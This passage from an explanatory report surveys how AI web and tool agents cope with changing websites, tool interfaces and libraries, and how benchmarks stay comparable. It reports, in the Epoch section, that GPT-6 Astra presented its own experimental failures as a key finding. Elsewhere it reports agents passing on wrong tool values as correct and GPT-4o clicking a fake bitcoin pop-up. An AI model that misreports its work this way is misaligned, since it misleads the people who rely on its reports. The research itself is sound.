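On WebArena, the agent typically gave up at once, and its average run fell from 12.6 steps to about three. On WebVoyager, a single instruction restored almost all the lost successes, so the agent had been able to recover but hadn't tried the obvious remedy. (For server errors, the paper's text gives a much smaller gain on WebVoyager than its results table does.) With the same instruction on REAL, agents took more steps but completed few more tasks.

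The effect of slow page scripts depended on the software that controlled the browser. Agents using Playwright got noticeably worse when delays exceeded five seconds, while the agent using Selenium got worse only when delays exceeded 30 seconds. A developer could fix part of this problem by setting a longer wait time, without changing the model.

The agents usually closed harmless pop-ups. But when a pop-up offered free bitcoin and had a large green button, GPT-4o clicked the button in 109 of 112 tasks. It often detected the problem only after landing on an unrelated website, and in some runs an agent then searched for the product there.

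These success rates are a poor guide to current agents. GPT-4o is an old model, and even without faults it scored far below the 33.5% that the same harness, SteP, had reached on WebArena with GPT-4. The finding that timing problems cause the largest losses has held up better, since it was also true of the newer models in *RealGUINoise*.

### Repairing a broken step

Software engineers had a similar problem long before AI agents. Companies test their websites with scripts that replay recorded clicks, and the scripts break when the site changes. According to earlier research reviewed in *SkillShift-Bench* (2026), this usually happens because a button has moved in the page's code or has a new name, and less often because the site has removed the function.

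A script finds a button through a selector, a description of where the button is in the code or what it is called. One way to keep the script working after a redesign is to choose selectors that are likely to stay valid, such as a button's visible label instead of its position. Another is to repair a selector after it fails. *Beyond LLM-based test automation* (2026) describes a program that deletes the failed selector and searches the page again for that one element, using a list of likely names such as "add to bag" and "add to cart". This takes about 3 to 5 seconds, while a language model takes 30 to 90 seconds to examine the whole page again.

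Agents can use the same idea for skills, which are procedures they save after a successful run to reuse later. *DRIVE* (2026) keeps a set of selectors for each saved step. The system adds a new selector to the set when a later run succeeds with it, and deletes skills that no longer work. It separately stores general advice about making decisions, written in plain language, so a new button name doesn't affect that advice.

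This kind of repair suits small changes. If a shop adds a step to its checkout, a new selector for the old button isn't enough, and the agent has to work out the new sequence. A repair can also be wrong without causing an error. A product page may have one "add to cart" button for the product and another for a recommended accessory, and a program that accepts the first match could order the accessory. An agent that checks the contents of the cart before paying would catch the mistake.

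*SkillShift-Bench* identifies two further limits. An agent may use a working procedure in a situation where it no longer applies, and no repair can prepare a stored procedure for a page that loads slowly on a particular day. The paper therefore leaves the stored procedures unchanged and adapts the part of the agent that carries them out.

Retraining the model is the slower alternative. *Continual GUI Agents* (2026) tests a training method meant to help a model keep up as interfaces change. The paper tests it only on new types of software and new screen resolutions, mainly with a 3-billion-parameter model, and leaves layout changes from app updates to future work.

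## What happens when the tools an agent calls change?

Many agents do part of their work by calling other programs directly, without using a screen. Each program, or tool, has a name, a plain-language description, and a list of inputs with their types, such as text or number. The harness shows these to the model, which replies with a tool's name and a value for each input. The harness then makes the call and gives the model the result.

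Many tools now come through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024. A program that offers tools this way is called an MCP server. Under the specification, Model Context Protocol (2025), a server can announce that its tools have changed, and the harness then fetches the new list. The standard itself also changes. For example, the July 2026 edition, Model Context Protocol (2026), allows more ways of describing inputs and results.

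Suppose an online shop's agent uses a tool called "quote_shipping", with the inputs "weight", in kilograms, and "country". For a 5 kg parcel to France, the agent sends a weight of 5 and gets a price of €18. If the shipping company renames "weight" to "parcel_weight", the old call fails with the error "unknown input: weight". The agent can read the error and correct the call.

Now suppose the company keeps the name but starts treating the number as grams. The same call succeeds and returns €2, the price of sending a 5-gram letter. The agent quotes €2 to the customer, and the shop loses €16. An agent that reads an updated description could convert the weight, but one that reuses a saved call gets no error that would prompt it to check the description. Few systems check saved calls against the current version of a tool, according to the survey *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026).

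### ToolBench and its simulated replacement

ToolBench, released in 2023, tested models on more than 16,000 real web APIs, the interfaces through which one program calls another. In *StableToolBench*, Guo, Cheng and colleagues (2024) retested the APIs and found that only 44.4% of calls succeeded. Not every failure means that an API had stopped working. About a quarter of all calls failed because of errors in the local copies of the documentation. Excluding those calls, the success rate would be about 60%. Some of the remaining failures may be mistakes by GPT-4 Turbo, which wrote the test calls.

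Guo and colleagues also reran four agents on one group of ToolBench tasks, months after the benchmark's release, and tested them on a simulated replacement. Each agent either followed a single sequence of steps or used a search that let it go back and try another.

| Agent | ToolBench, as published | ToolBench, rerun | StableToolBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, single line | 41.5% | 35.2% | 52.2% |
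| GPT-3.5, search | 54.5% | 53.2% | 60.3% |
| ToolLLaMA, single line | 25.0% | 15.0% | 32.3% |
| ToolLLaMA, search | 57.0% | 34.0% | 44.5% |

ToolLLaMA with search dropped from first place to third. Failed APIs probably explain only part of this, because ToolBench's AI grader was unreliable. Three runs of GPT-3.5 with search on the same day scored between 46.5% and 55.0%. The 23-point drop is much larger than that 8.5-point spread, but the two GPT-3.5 drops could be noise.

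When an agent calls a tool, StableToolBench returns a saved response if it has one among about 165,000. Otherwise it tries the real API, and if that fails, GPT-4 Turbo makes up a plausible response from the tool's documentation. When Guo and colleagues disabled half of the working tools, no agent's score changed by more than two points, whereas disabling tools on the original ToolBench had lowered scores considerably.

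The four agents ranked in the same order on StableToolBench as in the live rerun, and scored 7 to 17 points higher. Such comparisons of the same agents on live and simulated tools are rare. But StableToolBench also removed tasks that looked unsolvable and used a better grader, so the difference in scores doesn't show the effect of simulation alone.

Newer tools also disappear quickly. For *MCPEvol-Bench*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) checked remote MCP servers every week for three months, and the share that worked fell from 72.7% to 52.0%. They also traced the published versions of 515 servers and found that developers had changed or removed 54.6% of the original tools by the latest versions. *Exposed by Design* (2026), a security survey, found that 193 of 464 servers were unreachable about three days after the researchers had confirmed them, many probably because they were temporary.

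These figures count servers and tools, not completed tasks. No study has tested the same agent on the same live tools at regular intervals, so nobody knows how much an agent's success rate falls per month. The ToolBench rerun comes closest, but it compares only two dates.

### New names, new descriptions and extra tools

Most research changes the tools on purpose. *Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift* (Chattopadhyay, Halder and Roy, 2026) tested a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, on 300 tasks. Renaming inputs reduced the number of tasks it completed by two, adding outdated examples to the tool descriptions by four, and adding one extra tool with a similar description by 14. On a different set of 200 tasks with a heavier mix of changes, GPT-4o-mini's score fell only from 86.5% to 84.0%.

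Most of the losses were recovered by a program that checks each call against the current tool list and sends any errors back to the model, which then tries again. On the 200-task set, this raised Qwen3.5-9B's success rate from 59.0% to 79.5%, while a second try without the error messages reached only 61.0%. The repair worked because nearly all the failures were invalid or incomplete calls. It wouldn't catch the change from kilograms to grams, since a call that still uses kilograms would pass the check.

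Zheng, Wu and Chang (2026), in *ToolRobustBench*, changed both the tools and the data they return. The seven models averaged 97.9% on simple tasks with unchanged tools. They averaged 91.8% with altered names and descriptions, and 45.5% when the returned data was incomplete, garbled or contradictory. Four of the models scored as follows:

| Model | Unchanged tools | Altered names or descriptions | Damaged results |
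|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 96.8% | 56.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 100% | 92.6% | 51.2% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 98.4% | 85.6% | 50.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97.9% | 90.0% | 48.1% |

The last column understates the models' ability because the grader compares each response with the original answer, even when the test has deleted the information needed to find it. A person could recover at least part of the answer in only 7 of 20 cases with the most severe missing data. An agent that reported the missing information would presumably fail.

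*MCPEvol-Bench* tests larger changes. Liu and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 rewrite the code of 123 MCP servers in up to five rounds, while keeping their original functions working. Twelve models attempted the same 201 tasks before and after. An AI judge rated how well they fulfilled each task from 1 to 10, so these aren't success rates:

| Model | Original servers | After 3 rounds | After 5 rounds | Total change |
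|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 7.23 | 6.74 | 6.24 | −13.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.22 | 6.61 | 6.18 | −14.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7.15 | 6.93 | 6.77 | −5.3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 6.28 | 5.94 | 5.32 | −15.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.73 | 5.20 | 4.96 | −13.4% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 5.05 | 5.19 | 5.16 | +2.2% |

The top three models were almost tied on the original servers, but Opus 4.6 was clearly ahead after the changes. A benchmark with fixed tools would not have shown this difference.

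Adding tools lowered the ratings most, in line with what Chattopadhyay and colleagues found. Removing tools or inputs made little difference. The two studies got different results for changed descriptions, perhaps because some of the new descriptions in *MCPEvol-Bench* changed what the agent did. In one task, the agent had to find trains from Beijing to Shanghai. With the original description, it searched by city and earned full marks. The new description mentioned a tool for looking up station codes, so the agent searched only between two stations, and its rating fell to 5.

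Liu and colleagues interpret the losses as a failure to adapt, but each run starts fresh with the current tool list. Unless a model had learned the old tools from its training data, it had no earlier behavior to change. The rewritten toolsets may instead have been harder to use.

A smaller test used real older versions of the servers. GPT-5.4's rating was 12.3% lower on these than on the current versions, and Claude Opus 4.6's was 4.1% lower. Since both models did better on the newer versions, this test doesn't show that updates harm agents. The updates may have improved the tools, or the tasks may have suited the current versions better.

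A model's habits matter more when developers train it on particular tools. In *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?*, Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B in a sandbox and then changed the tools. They made one tool multiply a value by 0.1 instead of 0.5, keeping its inputs the same and updating its description. Models trained on examples and models trained by trial and error both performed worse across the study's changes, to varying degrees.

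### Do agents notice a wrong result?

In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) tested six models on 24 multi-step tasks, introducing one fault per run. The models were versions of Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek and Qwen3, with and without extended reasoning. An AI judge read what the agent wrote after the fault and decided whether the agent had treated the result as a problem. Kraishan also compared each run's final state with that of a normal run by the same model.

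| Fault | Agent treated it as a problem | Same final state as a normal run |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.8% | 63.3% |
| Timeout | 91.6% | 59.6% |
| Missing tool | 91.2% | 39.9% |
| Renamed input | 91.2% | 59.2% |
| Plausible wrong value | 58.8% | 60.4% |

Two normal runs ended in the same state just 63.3% of the time, so only the missing tool clearly hurt recovery. A real renaming might do more damage than this test suggests, because in the test, later calls in the same run worked normally.

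This measure leaves out what agents told the user, which may be why they seem to have recovered well from wrong values. An agent that repeats a wrong bank balance to the user changes nothing in the bank's database, so the final state still matches. In 39% of runs with a wrong value, the agent used or reported it as if it were correct.

Models with extended reasoning were 9.3 percentage points less likely to treat a fault as a problem than their counterparts without it. Telling two Claude models to check every result didn't help either. They noticed 59.6% of wrong values with the instruction and 60.6% without it.

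*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) reports more favourable results. Most models it tested recovered from tool errors, timeouts and malformed responses, with scores near the maximum on τ-bench. But those faults are usually visible, and the tests didn't include changes between API versions.

### Code for a changed library

Programmers build on libraries, collections of ready-made functions that also change between versions. A model may have learned an old version in training. Earlier research reviewed in *When Retrieval Hurts Code Completion* (2026) found that models often write code for outdated versions. It also found that structured information about the current version can improve the results, though this doesn't show that it fully solves the problem.

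Some changes are also hard to catch in testing. Python 3.12 adds decimal numbers more accurately than older versions, so a newly calculated total may no longer match the one in a company's ledger, even though nothing crashes. In *Accepted but Wrong*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built 73 repair tasks, nearly all based on documented changes in Python, the JavaScript system Node.js and the database SQLite. They measured how many wrong repairs would pass a pre-release check.

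The researchers first assembled every possible repair from a fixed set of code fragments. Checks with typical inputs passed 41.0% of the wrong repairs. Adding one test input based on the release note, the developers' description of the change, cut this to 6.5%. The researchers had written that input themselves, knowing the hidden tests, so they also had a low-cost OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna, write up to three inputs without seeing those tests. With the model's inputs, 7.0% of the wrong repairs passed.

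In a further experiment, models wrote whole programs. Among wrong programs by gpt-oss-20b that ran without errors, the extra input cut the share that passed from 51.7% to 11.4%. GPT-5.6 Luna wrote few wrong programs, but 48.1% of them still passed. In the fragment experiment, having models write their own tests from the release note before attempting a repair reduced the number of wrong repairs that passed, but not by a statistically significant amount. Having a model read current documentation therefore does not replace a separate test of the documented change.

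### When the world changes during a task

In most tool benchmarks, the environment stays the same while the agent is thinking. In *Gaia2*, which Meta first released in 2025, a simulated clock keeps running, and messages arrive and appointments change during the task. The benchmark has 1,120 scenarios set in a simulated phone with 12 apps and 101 tools (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026). In one timed task, the agent asks colleagues who will order a cab and must order one itself if nobody answers within three minutes.

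The grader compares every action that changes something, such as sending a message, with a reference solution, and also checks the timing. It agreed with human labels on 98% of 450 test runs. These are success rates for some of the models, all from 2025 or earlier:

| Model | Carrying out steps | Adapting to new events | Timed tasks | Noise | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 69.2% | 40.4% | 0.0% | 35.4% | 42.1% |
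| Claude Sonnet 4, with thinking | 62.1% | 42.1% | 8.5% | 31.2% | 37.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.9% | 38.1% | 8.1% | 27.7% | 34.8% |
| GPT-5, low reasoning | 52.7% | 30.2% | 2.3% | 28.3% | 34.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 39.2% | 17.5% | 7.3% | 20.4% | 25.8% |
| Kimi K2 | 34.2% | 24.0% | 0.8% | 18.8% | 20.1% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 31.9% | 19.2% | 5.2% | 13.1% | 18.2% |
| GPT-4o | 8.3% | 6.2% | 5.8% | 4.6% | 7.4% |
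| Llama 4 Maverick | 13.8% | 5.0% | 1.2% | 6.2% | 7.4% |

The overall score also includes searching, handling ambiguous requests and working with other agents. GPT-5 with high reasoning had the highest overall score but failed every timed task because it took too long to think. When Froger and colleagues stopped the clock while the models worked out what to do, GPT-5 completed 34.4% of the timed tasks, and Claude Sonnet 4 with thinking turned off rose from 8.1% to 26.7%. A faster server could therefore raise an agent's score on timed tasks without any change to the model.

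The scores in the noise column come from 160 of the scenarios, run with random tool failures, changed tool inputs and irrelevant events such as spam. If these have the same mix of tasks as the 800 original scenarios, noise lowered GPT-5's success rate from about 48% to 35%, and Claude Sonnet 4's from about 38% to 28%. The test combines all the disturbances, so we can't tell from it how much of the loss came from changes to the tools.

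## How can a benchmark include change and stay comparable?

In most of these experiments, researchers chose the changes and could undo them. A benchmark that runs for years also has to cope with unplanned changes. Freezing the websites keeps scores comparable across years, but the test gradually becomes less like the web people use. Running agents on live websites keeps the test current, but a difference between scores from different months could then come from changes in the agents, the sites or both.

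### How quickly web tasks expire

Xue and colleagues found that 47% of the roughly two-year-old Mind2Web tasks they sampled were invalid or had an outdated reference path. An invalid task might need a feature that the site has removed. With an outdated path, the recorded clicks no longer work, which ruins a static-trace benchmark but not a live one, where the agent can look for a new route.

*Web$hell* (2026) tested agents on WebWalkerQA, a set of questions that an agent answers by following links from a given page. The researchers dropped every question whose pages had vanished or no longer contained the answer, which left 420. *Mind2Web 2* (2025) gives the original number as 680, so about 38% had expired. Online-Mind2Web's organisers also keep a public log of the tasks they change, which gives a third estimate:

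| Benchmark | Period | Tasks expired or changed | Approximate yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mind2Web | About 2 years | 47% | 27% |
| WebWalkerQA | About 1¾ years | 38% | 24% |
| Online-Mind2Web | 9 months | 16% | 21% |

The yearly rates assume that the same share of the remaining tasks expires each year. They're rough, because the dates are approximate and the teams dropped tasks for different reasons, but they suggest that a benchmark on the live web loses roughly a fifth to a quarter of its tasks a year.

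Sandboxes also decay, but more slowly. The *Web$hell* researchers couldn't run 23 of WebArena's 812 tasks because they couldn't download the copy of Wikipedia those tasks need. *Surfer 2* (2025), a paper about a web and computer agent, describes manual repairs to WebArena's map site.

### What replacing tasks does to a comparison

Online-Mind2Web's organisers try to replace an expired task with one on the same website that takes a person a similar number of steps. The log on the *Online Mind2Web* dataset page lists six changed tasks in April 2025, 36 on 3 November, and ten more by 2 January 2026. Three of the April tasks changed again in November, so the log covers 49 of the 300 tasks.

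Without replacements, impossible tasks would accumulate and lower scores. If all 36 tasks in the November update had become impossible, a perfect agent would have scored 88% just before the update and 100% just after it.

These replacements can't explain most of the progress on the benchmark. Human-graded scores rose 36 points between Operator in 2025 and Navigator n1.5 in 2026. Even if Operator had failed all 49 old tasks and Navigator had passed all the new ones, that would account for only 16 of those points. A cleaner comparison would use only the 251 unchanged tasks. OSU NLP Group's *Online-Mind2Web Leaderboard* makes this possible for some agents by publishing human verdicts for each task. However, the websites behind those 251 tasks have been changing too.

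The policy also removes some of the change that a live benchmark is supposed to include. For example, the November update replaced tasks on websites that use CAPTCHAs, which customers' agents still run into.

The organisers also plan to revise the simple tasks once agents saturate the benchmark. Several scores are above 97%, so agents have probably saturated it already. Harder tasks would separate the top agents again, but the new scores would not be comparable with earlier ones.

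### Seven ways to handle change

| Design | What makes scores comparable | Main cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies of real websites | Every run has the same pages and data | Building the copies | The real sites move on |
| Repaired sandbox | The sites stay the same and the grading improves | Checking every task by hand | Old and new scores don't match |
| Several versions of one site | Every version has the same goals | Building each version | The designers choose the changes |
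| Maintained live tasks | Replacements are about as hard as the originals | Constant checking | Sites also change under the tasks that remain |
| Graders for changing answers | The requirements stay the same when the answer changes | Writing a grader for each task | A task can still get harder |
| Tasks renewed on a schedule | Organisers collect each batch in the same way | Finding and checking new tasks | Batches can differ in difficulty |
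| Private tasks | Developers can't tune an agent to hidden material | Organisers must run or grade every entry | Outsiders can't check the test |

Most benchmarks combine several of these. Mind2Web 2, for instance, keeps its graders private.

### Copies and repaired sandboxes

In *REAL*, Garg, Caples and colleagues built copies of 11 popular websites, including Amazon, Airbnb and Gmail, and wrote 112 tasks for them. Prices, messages and the date never change. The researchers host the copies, so testers don't need to install anything. Each copy stores its data in the visitor's browser, and the grader compares that data before and after the run. An AI judge grades tasks that ask for information.

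A tester can also add a fault by changing a setting in the web address. On the copy of Uber, one setting makes the search for a driver fail and another slows it down. Two agents tested a year apart can therefore face the same fault, which isn't possible on the real site.

But REAL logs the agent in automatically and has no CAPTCHAs, so it leaves out the obstacles that stopped many ClawBench runs. In 2025, people given three minutes per task completed 96.4% of the tasks, and the best model in the main comparison, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, completed 41.1%. OpenAI's Computer-Using Agent completed only 7.1%, although it had scored 58.1% on WebArena in January 2025. A poor match between the agent and the test software seems a likelier reason than a lack of skill, and freezing the websites doesn't prevent such mismatches.

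*WebArena Verified* keeps WebArena's original websites and replaces the grading. The tester records all the traffic between the browser and the site, and the agent reports its result in a fixed format. The grader needs only the recording and the report, so the tester can regrade old runs if the grading rules change.

The new rules are stricter in some ways. In one kind of task, where the agent has to report data, the old grader passed any agent that merely reached the right page. *Environment Maps* (2026) also found that graders written in the old style had passed some failed runs. The new rules are also more lenient in other ways, such as accepting different formats for the same date or amount. For one baseline agent, they reduced the number of correct runs marked as failures by about 11%. Because the changes can raise or lower a score, no simple formula converts an old WebArena score into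 a new one.

It is still better for teams to share one corrected benchmark than for each to make its own corrections. The *Surfer 2* team made its own corrections to 71 WebArena tasks and also changed the judging. Those tasks make up 8.7% of the benchmark, so the corrections alone could move a score by up to 8.7 points compared with an agent tested on the original.

Running the sandbox has also become easier. The original GitLab copy takes up more than 100 gigabytes, but in February 2026 ServiceNow announced versions of the sites up to 92% smaller in *A verified version of the WebArena Benchmark*. For more variety, researchers have to build a new test, such as *WebArena-Pro*, which has 300 tasks on 20 self-hosted applications. Its best score so far is 37.0%, for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which can't be compared with WebArena scores because the tasks are different.

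A sandbox can include change by having several versions of each site, like the six designs in TIMEWARP. Ishmam and Marino wrote automatic checks for 229 of its 231 goals, so most scores don't depend on an AI judge that might change.

### Grading an answer that changes

Many benchmarks avoid questions whose answers change from week to week. AssistantBench, for example, includes only questions with stable answers, which rules out anything about today's prices. *WebCanvas* instead scored 542 tasks on live websites by checking for 2,439 intermediate states, such as reaching a particular page. Xue and colleagues point out that website changes can break these checks too.

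*Mind2Web 2* tests agents that search the web and write an answer with links to their sources. Of its 130 tasks, 57 explicitly depend on current information. The grader doesn't store the right answer to a task. It stores the requirements, and checks them in three steps:

1. A model extracts the claims from the agent's answer, such as a product's name, price and link.
2. The grader opens each link, and a model checks whether the page supports the claim.
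3. The grader combines the results in a tree of requirements. If an essential requirement fails, everything that depends on it scores zero. Otherwise the score is the average of the remaining parts.

Suppose the task is to find five pieces of furniture within a budget. An agent that stays within the budget and gets three pieces right scores 60%. If it goes over the budget, it scores zero. The same grader works in March and September, even if every price has changed.

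To check the graders, the researchers reviewed 720 judgments and found seven real mistakes, an accuracy of 99%. The judgments covered only 30 answers, so the mistakes could have affected as many as seven answers. Building the benchmark took at least 1,000 hours, or nearly eight hours per task.

A benchmark that avoids questions with changing answers can also miss differences between agents. Most of the search agents did worse on the 57 time-dependent tasks than on the rest, while Operator, which uses live websites directly, did about as well or better. A test with only permanent answers would have made Operator look weaker relative to the search agents. But a grader of this kind can't detect whether a task has become harder, for example because a shop now hides its prices until the visitor chooses a store.

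### New tasks every month

Programming benchmarks are easier to renew because developers publish new bug reports every day. *SWE-bench Goes Live!* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2025) describes an automated pipeline that turns these reports into tasks. An AI agent installs the project as it was before developers fixed the bug and gets its tests running. The pipeline keeps a task only if at least one test fails before the fix and passes after it, and repeated runs give the same results.

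Old projects often fail to install because the libraries they use have changed. The researchers solved this with a program they call a time machine, which hides every library version released after the task's date. This keeps each task fixed while the benchmark as a whole keeps changing.

The first release of *SWE-bench-Live* had 1,319 tasks from 93 projects. Since September 2025, the organisers have added 50 tasks a month and kept two smaller sets frozen for comparisons, according to the project page. However, answers to the frozen tasks can end up in a model's training data. According to the same page, this may have happened with Claude 4.5, because its training data runs to July 2025.

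OpenHands with Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 43.2% of SWE-bench Verified but only 19.25% of the new benchmark. Zhang and colleagues suspect overfitting to the older test. Some of the gap must have another cause, because OpenAI had removed tasks with serious faults when it created Verified, and nobody had done the same for the new benchmark. The agent also solved 23.0% of the new tasks from projects in the original SWE-bench, compared with 18.9% of those from other projects. With 216 tasks in the smaller group, that difference has a standard error of about 3 points, so it could be due to chance.

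More usefully, the agent's success rate stayed fairly stable across tasks from five successive quarters. It would have dropped if the newer tasks had been much harder. Organisers can use this check to add tasks without guessing at their difficulty.

Small batches make monthly scores noisy. With 50 tasks and a success rate near 50%, the standard error is about 7 percentage points. SWE-rebench, a similar project, has moved to larger batches, and AI-Radar's *SWE-rebench Leaderboard* reports 110 new tasks for March to May 2026. A batch of that size reduces the error to just under 5 points, but readers wait longer for new results. SWE-rebench's organisers also run every model themselves in one fixed harness, so readers don't mistake the effect of a harness change for progress.

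Organisers can also renew a test gradually. *LiveBench* (2024), a benchmark for language models, replaces about a sixth of its questions in each update and the whole set in about six months. Consecutive versions share most of their questions, so a reader could use the shared questions to compare a model tested on one version with a model tested on the next.

New versions of a benchmark can reflect what people want from agents, as well as add tasks the agents haven't seen. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) base *Claw-Eval-Live* on the 500 most popular skills on ClawHub, a site where people download add-ons for agents. They group the skills into types of work and write more tasks for the popular types. They plan to repeat this every quarter, leaving each published release unchanged. In the first release, Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest success rate, at 66.7% of 105 tasks.

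The organisers started with 157 candidate tasks and a ranking of models from a pilot test. A program then picked the 105 tasks whose results best matched the pilot ranking, while covering every type of work. The selection therefore partly determines the published ranking. If the organisers do this every quarter, a stable order of models from one release to the next will be weak evidence that the differences between them are real.

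Running the release costs $0.56 to $31.61 per model, or about $77 for all 13. Rerunning last quarter's models on each new release would therefore cost very little, and it would show how much of a change in scores comes from the tasks.

### What private tasks can protect

*Mind2Web 2* publishes the wording of its 120 main test tasks but keeps the graders private, and developers send in their agents' answers. AssistantBench does much the same with 181 tasks, as *The BrowserGym Ecosystem for Web Agent Research* (2024) describes. Developers therefore can't train an agent against the official grader, but they can still practise on the tasks, because anyone can read them and work out the answers.

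Hiding the tasks as well gives more protection, but testing a commercial model still requires sending them to its provider. Private tasks on live websites also expire like public ones. Any user can report that a public task's page has gone, as happened with Online-Mind2Web, but only the organisers can notice when a private task expires.

### Measuring progress with a frozen agent

An organiser can estimate the effect of changing websites by keeping one old agent exactly as it was and testing it again beside the new ones. This is a reference agent. In the following example, all the numbers are invented:

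| Agent | March | September |
|---|---|---|
| Reference agent, unchanged | 50% | 44% |
| Best new agent at the time | 50% | 58% |

The best score rose by 8 points. But the unchanged agent lost 6 points, so the test seems to have become harder. The estimated gain is

(58 − 50) − (44 − 50) = 14 points.

This estimate depends on three assumptions:

- The reference agent really is unchanged. Providers can alter or withdraw a commercial model, so one with downloadable weights is a safer choice.
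- Both agents face the same tasks, grader and limits, in the same weeks.
- The changes cost both agents the same number of points.

The last assumption is the most doubtful. In *MCPEvol-Bench*, the same changes lowered GPT-5.4's score far more than Claude Opus 4.6's. In the March-to-September example, if the changes didn't affect the September agent at all, it would also have scored 58% on the March websites, and the gain is only 8 points. If they reduced its successes by 12%, as they did the reference agent's, it would have scored about 66% in March, and the gain is 16 points. Testing two reference agents, one weak and one strong, would show which assumption is closer to the truth.

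An old agent also has an old browser, which websites may start to block. Its score would then fall for a reason that doesn't affect newer agents, and the estimated gain would be too high. The organisers should therefore count blocked runs separately.

The estimate of 14 points is also uncertain. With 300 tasks, one run each and independent errors, its standard error is 5.7 points, so the true gain could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 25 points. Using March's best agent as the reference would reduce the standard error to about 4 points, because the gain would then be the difference between two September scores, 58% and 44%. The standard error would be smaller still if both agents tend to fail the same tasks.

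Human grading would be the main expense on Online-Mind2Web. Careerflow's *Submit Your Agent for Evaluation* lists a price of $10 per run after a developer's first full set, so regrading a reference agent's 300 runs would cost about $3,000.

### What a dated score should record

OpenAI reported a success rate of 87% for Operator on WebVoyager. *Emergence WebVoyager* tested the same agent on a revised version of the benchmark, with written rules for wording the tasks, handling failed runs and labelling the results. Operator scored 68.6%. Part of the gap may come from the revised tasks, but a reader can't work out how much unless both scores come with a record of how the test was run. That record should include:

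- *Task version.* The name of a benchmark isn't enough. An early abstract for *WebArena Verified* gives its hard subset 137 tasks, while later documentation gives it 258.
- *Run dates.* HAL's *Online Mind2Web* leaderboard lists the month each model came out but has no column for when the test took place, which matters more on a live benchmark.
- *Harness and settings.* Epoch AI significantly upgraded its harness for SWE-bench Verified in February 2026 and put a notice on the results page, so readers know not to compare scores across that date.
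- *Grader version.* This includes the model behind an AI judge. OSU NLP Group tells developers to use o4-mini for WebJudge, which keeps scores comparable for as long as OpenAI offers that model.
- *Attempts.* Readers need the number of runs per task, and whether the score is their average or the best one.
- *Blocked and expired tasks.* Epoch AI, for example, states that it uses 484 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified.
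- *Uncertainty.* Each score needs a margin of error.

Software can record part of this automatically. *WebArena Verified* writes a result file for each task that lists the task's revision number, the benchmark version, and checksums for the grader and the task data. A checksum is a short code that changes whenever the file does, so two testers can confirm they used the same grader. The example file in the benchmark's guide doesn't include the model, the harness or the date, so a tester has to add those.

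A score can change by several points depending on whether it includes blocked and expired tasks. Suppose an agent completes 174 of 300 tasks, 4 tasks have expired, and bot checks block the agent on another 26. Its success rate is 58.0% of all tasks, 58.8% of unexpired tasks, and 64.4% of tasks that were neither expired nor blocked. The 58.8% is the best guide for a customer, who gets nothing from a blocked run. The 64.4% is more useful to a researcher comparing the skill of two models. If the developer publishes all the counts, customers and researchers can calculate the rate they need.

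## Do higher-ranked agents do better at real work?

In most jobs, the person who receives the work decides whether it is good enough, often with no reference answer to compare it with. A report that is mostly right can still take a colleague hours to fix. Some researchers have therefore started giving agents real assignments and asking professionals to judge the results. These tests are slow and expensive, so most are small, and several cover only one workplace.

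### Epoch AI's own jobs

Epoch AI has tried three times in 2026 to have AI do its employees' work. In February, researcher Anson Ho gave AI his own tasks, and it failed all of them. In October, Epoch gave six models 11 tasks based on its regular work. The tasks covered graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Each model got its own workspace and Google account, about as much background as a new employee would get, and one attempt per task with no human help.

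Epoch graded the agents' results against lists of requirements, using the standards it applies to its staff. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, meeting 65% of the requirements on average. Epoch would hand over a task only if an agent met every requirement, and it would have rejected or sent back every one of these results if an employee had submitted it.

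Agents that score 65% may have met mostly the easier requirements, so the score doesn't mean they can do two thirds of the job. GPT-6 Astra, for example, gave the models in its pilot experiment too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs returned nothing. Astra then presented these failures as a key finding about the models, which would have misled anyone who trusted its report. Fable 5.1 produced a chart too crowded to read easily, even though it had many examples of Epoch's graphic style to work from.

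The agents did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis. That fits the near-perfect scores in Artificial Analysis's office test.

Epoch repeated the exercise in November with six newer models. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the employee standard, not even Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which had the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single number that combines results from many benchmarks.

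The October results are better evidence of whether index rankings carry over to real work. GPT-6 Astra shared first place on the index, with 169 points, and shared the lead on the staff tasks. Fable 5.1 scored 166 on the index but did about as well as Astra on the staff tasks. Models with downloadable weights did worse and struggled even with the well-defined work. The broad order seems to carry over, but a three-point lead on the index did not predict better work. With 11 tasks and one attempt at each, the test couldn't reliably detect a small difference.

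Epoch also removes tasks that agents have mastered. It dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. The remaining tasks are harder on average, so the scores understate how much of Epoch's work agents can do. The scores also come from a single research organisation. A company that mostly needs routine data analysis might find the same agents much more useful.

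### Code that passes the tests but not the reviewer

Programming allows a closer comparison because people can judge the same work that the benchmark graded. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, did this in *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), using code that agents had written for SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark that OpenAI has since stopped using. A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a project's code. The project's maintainers review it and decide whether to merge it into the official version.

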